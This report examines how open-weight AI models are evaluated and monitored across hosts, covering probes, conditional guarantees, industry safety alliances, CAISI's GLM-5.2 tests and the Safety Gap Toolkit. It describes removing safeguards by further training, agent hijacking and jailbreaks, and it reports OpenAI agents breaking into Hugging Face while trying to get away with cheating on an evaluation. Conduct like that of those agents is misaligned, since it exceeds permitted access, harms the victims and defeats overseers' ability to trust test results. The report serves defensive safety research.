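# Safety evaluation and monitoring of open-weight models: what shared tools across hosting platforms can and cannot guarantee

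## What changes when a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon have all released such models. Many companies and private users run copies on their own computers and can alter them as they like, so no single organisation can test, monitor or withdraw every copy. Developers that keep their weights private can do all three, and much of their safety work depends on this. A few companies are now looking for a shared way to do such work for open-weight models. In September 2026, the research lab of Baseten, which runs models for paying customers, joined the model-sharing site Hugging Face and Goodfire, a firm that studies how models work internally, to develop and publish tools for training, evaluating and monitoring open-weight models.

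How much shared tools can achieve depends on who holds a model's files at each stage and what that party can see.

### Weights, activations and further training

A language model turns text into numbers, runs a long series of calculations on them and turns the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers in those calculations. A large model has billions or trillions of them. During training, the developer adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well.

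Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular piece of text. In the simplest case, a layer computes h = f(Wx), where x is the list of input numbers, W is a table of weights, f is a simple fixed function, and h is the list of activations passed to the next layer. W is the same for every user, but h changes with every word. Whoever runs the model can read the activations, while a customer who uses it over the internet normally gets only the finished text. An activation probe is a monitor that uses a small classifier to recognise a topic or behaviour from h, so it needs access to the machine running the model.

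Further training, or fine-tuning, starts from finished weights and adjusts them on new examples. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, with 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot did that training itself, but anyone with K3's files and enough hardware could train the model further for their own purposes. The result is a derivative model. Its W differs from the original's, so the same prompt produces different activations and perhaps a different answer. People also make derivatives by merging two models, by editing weights directly, or by quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so the model costs less to run.

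A model's weights are large files. Those of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 parts, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Downloading the weights is much easier than using them. Mozilla's configuration for running K3 lists 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips), and Mozilla describes the model as open but says most who hold it can't run it.

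A developer that publishes a model's weights may publish nothing else. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outside testers can therefore examine what such a model does, but they usually cannot check what data it was trained on.

### From the developer to the user

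On 23 October 2026 Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to Moonshot's service. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the company had promised to release the full weights by 4 November. For those twelve days K3.1 Pro was, in practice, a closed model. Publishing the weights then divided control over the model among several parties.

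| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to its own service | Its own service and future versions | Its own service |
| Repository, such as Hugging Face | Uploaded files and downloads | Labels and access rules on its site | Further downloads from its site |
| Inference provider (host) | Prompts, responses and activations on its machines | The copy it runs, its precision, its filters and monitors | Requests, accounts, or the model on its service |
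| Application | Its own users' requests and the answers | Its instructions to the model, its filters, its choice of host | Its own users' access |
| Self-hosting user | Everything on their own machine | Everything, including the weights | Their own use |
| For comparison: operator of a closed model | Requests to the model, the activations and the accounts | Weights, filters and monitors, for all users at once | Any request, any account, or the whole model |

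Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a model becomes much less accessible when a hosting service drops it, but nothing reliably prevents people from using and sharing the copies they already have. They add that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find the models that break their rules, given how many there are.

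The host is in a stronger position because it can check each request as it comes in. OpenRouter, a service that routes applications' requests to many hosts, tells its customers that hosts differ in how long they retain data and whether they may train on it. The cloud company DigitalOcean stores prompts from batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests together, only for the purposes of the job, but it retains content that violates its policies for up to a year for law enforcement. When DigitalOcean passes batch jobs on to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, those companies' storage policies apply, so the developer of a closed model stays involved even when another company sells the access.

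Some hosts promise zero data retention, meaning that they don't store prompts or responses, but they can still check live traffic. OpenRouter screens all requests for child sexual abuse material, including those under zero data retention, and may keep what it flags for human review and reporting. It also stores metadata for every request, such as the response time and the number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). A runtime monitor could work under the same terms, but investigators trying to reconstruct a slow, many-step misuse weeks later would have much less evidence.

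A user who self-hosts a model is at the end of the chain and answers to nobody else in it. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that OpenRouter's usage statistics cover only models offered through its managed service and miss the models of under 15 billion parameters that people run on ordinary computers.

### What a closed model's operator can still do

With a closed model, one company holds the weights, the accounts and the logs. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the company monitor usage, limit request rates, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The company loses all of these options for a copy that somebody has downloaded.

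Companies have used their control over closed models to ban users and withdraw a faulty update. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. They contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, which OpenAI could not have rolled back in the same way. When a model is closed, governments can also address the company that controls access to it. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* mentions a US export control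 directive, since lifted, that sought to restrict access to the latest versions of Anthropic's Mythos.

Central control can also block legitimate security work. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack. The company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

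### Three properties, and the benefits that come with them

According to Casper and colleagues, the risks of open-weight models are hard to manage because people can modify the models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

Modification covers both the weights and everything around them. A developer can ship a filter with its model, but users can leave it out, and with enough further training anyone can undo the safeguards inside the weights. Use without oversight is possible because no single party in the chain above sees all the requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes irreversible spread as a one-way step, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. This account is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which publishes the GLM open-weight models, wrote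 it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework also notes that when a developer repairs a flaw, the repair reaches only the downstream users who choose to install it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats five properties of open-weight models listed by Kapoor and colleagues in 2024: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run a model locally, the inability to take access back, and the inability to monitor or moderate use. All five follow from publishing the weights, though the first three seem like advantages and the last two like drawbacks.

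Publishing a model's weights has considerable advantages. Casper and colleagues say it widens research and makes power less concentrated. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that users can keep their data away from the developer and build on a model that no provider can change or retire. Some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights, as does much of the work on monitors. Goodfire, for example, can build an activation probe for an open-weight model without asking its developer, whereas a closed model's operator decides who can access its internals.

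People disagree about whether openness helps safety overall. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a public letter that open weights broaden defence and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that it seemed at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests. Casper and colleagues, who include researchers at universities, government institutes and Hugging Face, think it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add to that already posed by closed models.

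### Evaluation, monitoring and guarantees

Evaluation means testing a model before it goes into use, or between uses. In one of AISI's evaluations, a model has to carry out a 32-step cyberattack on its own against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI ran it ten times per model, with a cap on the amount of text the model could process, and counted the steps completed. Each result applies only to the weights tested, under those settings. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. However, the network had no active defenders, which makes the attack easier than a real one.

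Monitoring means checking a model while somebody is using it. A runtime monitor gives a verdict on a particular exchange, and the host can then block the answer, ask a person to look, or close the account. Anyone who has the files can run an evaluation, but a monitor works only with the consent of whoever controls the machine. (Casper and colleagues also write of "post-deployment monitoring", by which they mean tracing where models have spread and how people have changed them. A runtime monitor does something else.)

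Neither activity makes a model safe in general. Casper and colleagues write that the usual methods of closed developers provide no reliable assurance for open-weight models, and according to AISI no current approach guarantees safety. Narrower promises are possible. A guarantee about a published model is a conditional claim, and it has to name:

- the copies it covers, for instance the files that Moonshot published on 4 November and no derivatives of them
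- the hosts it covers
- the conditions of use, such as the language, the length of the input and the tools that the model can reach
- the property claimed
- the error rate, which for a monitor means both the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that it flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags).

A guarantee can take this form: for any copy in the set C, on any host in the set H, under conditions K, the probability that the property fails is at most ε. For example, a host might promise that its monitor flags at least 95% of requests for working attack code and at most one in 1,000 harmless requests, provided the requests are in English and the model is unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro running on the host's own servers. Outsiders could test that promise and might find it false, but they could not test a claim as vague as "Kimi K3.1 Pro is safe to deploy."

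The first two items limit what the last can achieve. Take the same monitor, and suppose that 40% of all such harmful requests to copies of the model go to hosts that use it. It then flags 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%, of the total. A perfect monitor on the same hosts would flag 40%. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The question has become pressing because open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day each day until a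 better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing models could be longer.

Other measures give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag on its own capability index has averaged four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months. The general gap has therefore stayed small but has not clearly closed.

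The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April and 171 for the closed leaders. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months with the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used different tests, and the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before the large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, so the two results do not show the gap widening again.

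*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. Anthropic had given its model only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but evidence from Epoch AI points the same way. GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same ability. AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as defenders' time to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

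Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but few people have the hardware to run them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, and most other users of a model the size of Kimi K3 will need a host. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. The protection this provides is temporary, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics processor match the frontier within a year or less. Hosts have about that long before a capability they monitor is also running on machines they cannot monitor.

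## What have hosting platforms and interpretability firms proposed?

On 17 September 2026, TechCrunch reported a partnership between Base Labs (Baseten's research lab), Hugging Face and Goodfire. Baseten hosts models, so it can put monitors on the machines it operates. Hugging Face decides what appears beside the model files on its site. Goodfire, an interpretability firm, builds activation probes.

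The hosting platforms are large. Baseten processed more than 1 billion requests a day in mid-2026, on 87 computing clusters across 18 clouds, according to SVDaily's *Baseten Reels In $1.5 Billion Series F* (2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive says Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users (Huang, 2026).

But none of the three makes the models most customers want. Mint's *The $13 Billion AI Startup Betting on Cheaper Alternatives to OpenAI, Anthropic* reported in June that the most popular open models came from China, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's Kimi. The partners therefore start working on these models after the weights are public, and what they add reaches only people who choose a treated copy or a monitored host.

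### Base Labs' safety stack

Two weeks before TechCrunch's report, Base Labs published *Our research agenda*, which names two barriers to wider use of the best open-weight models, particularly in the United States. Companies doubt that they can adapt the models to real applications and that the models are secure. To address the security concern, Base Labs wants to build a "safety stack" that would remove trigger words and censorship from models and then train them towards chosen values.

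A trigger word activates a backdoor in a model. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a prompt names a particular organisation, and then leave a security hole. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, cites independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for certain users. These results don't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, since a model can pick up such a pattern by accident in training.

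Censorship is easier to find, because an evaluator can ask a model about subjects the Chinese government restricts and compare its answers with those of other models. The Manhattan Institute points out that Chinese developers must follow their government's content rules.

Base Labs' third aim is to use "constitutional alignment" to give models values "more aligned with American open-source". In the usual version of this method, developers write a list of principles, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to those principles, and the developers train it on the improved answers. The agenda doesn't list the principles or say who would choose them. Almost any customer would want a backdoor removed, but a hospital in Germany or a newspaper in India may not want American values in place of Chinese ones.

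Putting a model through the stack produces a derivative model. Any guarantee would cover only the treated copies, not the original, which remains available for download. Users could also undo the new training, as they can with any safeguard in published weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless". He is right about users who want to remove them, but the stack could still work well for a bank that wants a clean model and so has no reason to undo the training.

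Base Labs describes the stack as protecting customers from the model. The description does not cover protecting the public from a customer who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A host would need filters or runtime monitors for that.

The agenda's plans for evaluation also focus more on usefulness than on safety. Base Labs says Baseten sees "the full spectrum of tasks" people use language models for, and Base Labs wants to use this knowledge to build benchmarks that track real use over time. It also plans a public hub for training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring), where people could run the same version of a benchmark on different models. Such a hub would also suit shared safety tests, because laboratories can compare results only if they ran the same test.

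It is less clear how Baseten would build benchmarks from its customers' work while promising them privacy. In November it began selling open models with zero data retention through Microsoft Foundry, a platform for AI applications, though terms may differ elsewhere on Baseten's service. Baseten could sort requests into categories as they arrive and keep only the counts, but outside researchers would then have no original prompts to check the sorting against.

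### What the partners have delivered

Base Labs promises in its charter, *We exist to build the science of training in the open*, to "publish without exception", including negative results. Its next commitment is weaker, as it hopes to make results, methods and data public "whenever possible".

On 3 December 2026, eleven weeks after TechCrunch's report, Base Labs' *All research, in chronological order* listed six items, all from October and November. Three are about training methods, two present what the lab calls decision models, and one is about translating caches, the intermediate results that a model keeps as it reads. Earlier in the year, Baseten had published similar research on learning rates, shrinking caches and training a legal agent. The Base Labs list is meant to be complete, but no title on it mentions safety, evaluation or monitoring, so the safety stack doesn't appear to be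 on it. However, eleven weeks is a short time in research, and a paper may include safety experiments that its title doesn't mention.

Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) on the day of TechCrunch's report. It presents activation probes for reward hacking, which is when a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's monitors went live on Baseten in October.

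That September, Goodfire also worked with Ai2, a research institute outside the partnership that publishes its whole post-training process, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Using this material, Goodfire predicted changes in a model's behaviour before a full training run. It also traced a loss of safety to individual preference examples, which teach a model which of two answers is better, then tested targeted corrections. Goodfire could not repeat this for most leading open-weight models because their developers do not publish their training data.

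### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two other groups are building shared safety tools, and Hugging Face belongs to both. One, the Open Secure AI Alliance, grew out of an attack on Hugging Face.

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face on their own initiative. Goodfire says the agents were looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, blamed engineering mistakes at his own company, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

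Hugging Face's investigators ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines after closed models' safeguards had blocked their work. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain an intrusion, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the alliance's founding statement.

Nvidia concludes that defenders need capable AI they can inspect and run themselves. The break-in is good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence about the safety of open-weight models in general. The attacking agents belonged to a developer that had full control of its models and still failed to contain them, so central control does not guarantee safety either. But as far as these accounts show, no open-weight model was used in the attack, and the incident did not show whether a host could catch someone misusing one.

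### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the alliance in late July. It aims to make open models, their weights and agent harnesses safer to build and deploy, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), in which a founding member explains why it joined. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and limits what it can do with them.

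The Open Secure AI Alliance launched with 37 partners, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), and had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*). A later, much longer list of partners includes Mistral, Amazon and Baseten's competitor Fireworks AI, but not Baseten or Goodfire. Although the alliance is for open models, the list also omits Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which develop some of the most popular ones.

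Its members mostly contribute tools they built separately. Nvidia's OpenShell restricts what an agent can see and do on a computer. Garak, also from Nvidia, tests a model for data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass its safeguards. Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier that checks content for safety. The coding company Cognition published a test of alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones, and found that further training can reduce those risks. Cognition's contribution is the closest of these to what Base Labs, Hugging Face and Goodfire have promised.

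A company that hosts its own model can install most of these tools, which is an advantage over a monitor that runs only on one host's servers, but a criminal who hosts a model can leave the tools out.

A working group of the alliance is also drafting guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment in August. Under the draft, organisations would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and the exchange would inform those affected, look for controls that fail repeatedly and publish recommendations. Also in August, Campus Technology noted that the alliance had not announced an integrated platform, a reference architecture (a standard design for fitting the parts together) or a release schedule.

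The alliance also has a political aim. In the founding statement, Nvidia asks regulators to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions on them. It also accepts that users can weaken safeguards, and calls for strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and rapid repair.

### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is older than the alliance and has a different purpose. It builds open, community-governed tools against harm on online services, and Hugging Face is a founding member. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model trained for safety work, in autumn 2025, ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* announced the ROOST Model Community. Anyone can join, and the members are researchers and practitioners who use open models to protect online spaces. ROOST, OpenAI and Hugging Face held a hackathon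 in San Francisco on 8 December 2025 to help start the community. According to ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon*, the community also puts these practitioners in direct contact with model developers.

ROOST uses open models as safety tools. A forum operator, for example, might use one to check members' posts. Base Labs and its partners want to check the open models themselves. The two kinds of work overlap because a host can use a safety classifier to check another model's prompts and responses. This doesn't require access to that model's activations, so it also works for a company whose model runs on someone else's server.

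A classifier of this kind can be no better than the rules it applies. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, a community article from November 2025, objects that OpenAI had opened its tools but not the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. The same objection applies to Base Labs' safety stack. If Base Labs publishes its training code but not its constitution, outsiders will be able to repeat the procedure without knowing what the lab was trying to teach.

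### Who gains if customers trust open models?

According to Mint, Baseten gets computing capacity from about 20 cloud providers and sells customers the software and capacity to run open models. Each company that decides an open model is safe enough is a possible customer. Investors expect many such customers, and Inc. Russia reported that Baseten had raised another $3 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion, more than double its valuation in June.

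This gives Baseten a good reason to find and remove backdoors, but less reason to announce a fault it can't repair in a model that many customers already use. Baseten also describes itself as a partner of smaller laboratories whose models it serves, so some bad test results would embarrass its partners.

The three firms have commercial ties to one another and to Nvidia. Hugging Face already lets its users run models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on Baseten. Nvidia was an anchor investor in Baseten's $300 million round in January 2026, according to Baseten, and invested again in its latest round. On 3 September, two weeks before the partnership became public, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Delangue says Hugging Face approached Nvidia first because it needed more resources and scale.

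Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, that users will be able to choose their cloud, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. He also says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, where it has published more than 500 models. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own a site where its own models are evaluated, hold a stake in a host that competes to run such models, and have a chip business that grows as people run more of them. Huang's promises don't cover who would decide how Hugging Face tests Nvidia's models.

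Goodfire sells its technology to AI developers. In November 2026 it agreed to work inside OpenAI, and its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training to find faults. Goodfire intends to publish some of what it learns, but ITPro reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire. A senior OpenAI manager suggested a price above $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relays in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The funding round described in Goodfire's *Our Series B* had valued the firm at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's managers thought they could do better in the long run by staying independent and selling to several developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in the firm in 2025.

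Goodfire therefore has a business reason to remain neutral between developers, which should reassure its partners somewhat. However, OpenAI is also a client, and Goodfire is building safety tools for the open-weight models that compete with OpenAI's. There is no indication in these accounts that the relationship with OpenAI has influenced Goodfire's work.

### Should the same firms build the tools and judge them?

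The practical case for letting these firms build the tools is strong. A university can design an activation probe but needs a host to deploy it, and the probe must use little enough compute to run on a very large number of requests. Hugging Face could show test results on a model's download page, where they would reach more users than a journal article would. The firms also have money and a commercial reason to spend it now, before any law requires them to.

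Platforms have made good shared tools before. Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a file format for model weights that prevents hidden code from running when someone loads the file. The company has since offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, a good precedent for handing over control of a tool once it works.

However, outsiders can easily check a file format by examining the specification and trying to break it, whereas only the host can see how a monitor performs on private customer traffic. The host also decides how sensitive the monitor should be, and it has an incentive to be lenient because a false alarm annoys a paying customer at once, while a missed attack may never be discovered. Casper and colleagues argue that, for safety claims about models, openness about research, methods and evaluations matters as well as openness about weights. A host that publishes its probe but not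 its error rates would meet only part of that standard.

Besides Goodfire, OpenAI has agreed to give access to Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate AI models. Depending on the task, they may see unfinished models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI made these arrangements under political pressure, and they support its earlier commitment to independent assessment in an accord with the White House. Base Labs' agenda and charter contain no comparable offer to outsiders.

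The Manhattan Institute proposes bringing in independent evaluators earlier, before a model is released. American AI companies would get antitrust protection so they could cooperate on security. In exchange, they would release open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. This would help with American models, but it wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, whose weights Baseten already runs.

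For those models, it makes sense for the firms to build and operate the tools and for someone else to test them. An outside group could write its own harmful and harmless prompts, keep them secret, and send them to Baseten through ordinary accounts. Baseten would then disclose which ones its monitor had flagged. The group could calculate the monitor's detection and false-positive rates on those prompts without seeing any customer's data. It would still need Baseten's help to learn how often the monitor raises false alarms on real traffic.

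## What can testing a published model show?

A thorough evaluation of an open-weight model has six steps. Testers specify the exact model files, choose a threat to test for, run the model as released, run it again with its safeguards weakened, compare the results with what other models can already do, and publish the findings with the test conditions.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a good public example of most of these steps. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests AI models for the US government.

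### From the files to the first results

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It avoided Z.ai's service and other hosts because it thought their results might differ, especially on safeguards. It chose a quantised version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. Testers should identify the files at this level of detail, ideally with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change.

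CAISI then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and reproduced the scores. This check helps detect a faulty set-up, which can make a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. The prompt format also affected results. CAISI used one from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Which copy of a model to test depends on the threat. In agent hijacking, a stranger hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. The agent's user is the victim and wants the safeguards to work, so the released model is the right one to test. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It also used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but fewer than the closed American models. These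 results would help a bank choose a model for its own agents.

In misuse, the user is the attacker. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on 10 tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, with up to 300 messages each. The nonprofit SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These findings are probably compatible. CAISI suggests that the model's safeguards react to openly malicious wording, which someone building an exploit doesn't need.

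### Why refusals measure the wrong thing

A refusal rate describes the copy that the developer published. An attacker who can change the weights has no reason to use that copy.

CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Removing the safeguards would probably make little difference for building exploits, since the model refused none of those requests. But GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive biology questions, and a modified copy could answer more of them.

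A model can score far lower as released than it does after modification. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI modified it to be as capable as possible in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The released model's score correctly measured its refusals but would have been a badly misleading measure of what it knew.

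### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published software for measuring this difference. They tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The toolkit tests a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse. To test knowledge, it uses nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, but they cover subjects relevant to weapons and attacks. The toolkit checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused.

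For willingness, it uses open-ended dangerous requests: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. An automated grader decides whether the model complied. The two results are then multiplied:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is this score without safeguards minus the score as released. For the largest Llama model, the biology score as released is 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. Without safeguards it is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, so the gap is 0.65.

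The table gives the biology results for one removal method that Dombrowski and colleagues used on all ten models. The gaps are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
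| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 51% | 74% | 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with scale. It does in both model families overall, though not at every step, and the reasons differ somewhat between the two.

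The released versions of nearly all the Llama models refused dangerous requests. Someone who tested only those versions would have rated the smallest and largest models about equally safe, with scores of 0.01 and 0.03. Removing the safeguards raised the scores to 0.33 and 0.68 but barely changed accuracy, so Meta's safety training had mainly trained the models to refuse questions they could answer.

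The small Qwen models had few safeguards to remove, because they already complied with about three quarters of the requests. Much of the growth in the gap between Qwen scores with and without safeguards comes from larger models refusing more often as released. A gap near zero can therefore mean that a model had no working safeguards. The score without safeguards is the one to use for judging how dangerous a published model could be, and the gap helps judge how much of that danger the safeguards were hiding.

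A second removal method raised compliance with the biology requests to at least 98% in every model of 7 billion parameters or more on which it worked. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't make a good version of the 405-billion-parameter model this way, so its 80% figure may be too low. The first method lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in the largest models. The second left their quality almost unchanged, so an attacker doesn't necessarily have to accept a less useful model.

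Safeguards can also disappear by accident. When the researchers trained the 405-billion-parameter model further on only safe answers, its compliance with biological weapons requests rose from 3% to as much as 77%. A company adapting a model for ordinary work could weaken its safeguards in the same way without noticing, unless it repeated the safety tests afterwards.

The pattern was similar in the other subjects. The largest Llama model answered 62% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, and its compliance with requests about cyberattacks rose from 5% to 87%.

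The score is a rough proxy for danger. A model with no relevant knowledge would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by chance, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with every request. The toolkit also doesn't check whether the answers to dangerous requests are correct. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such set, and publishing one could help attackers.

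The models are from 2024 and had ordinary safeguards, so the numbers don't apply to models whose developers built in stronger protection. As published, the toolkit cannot remove safeguards from a quantised model or one that needs several machines. The researchers had to write separate code for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama. Kimi K3, which needs dozens of accelerators, would be even harder. A shared version of the toolkit would have to support models this large before it could test the strongest open-weight models.

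### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

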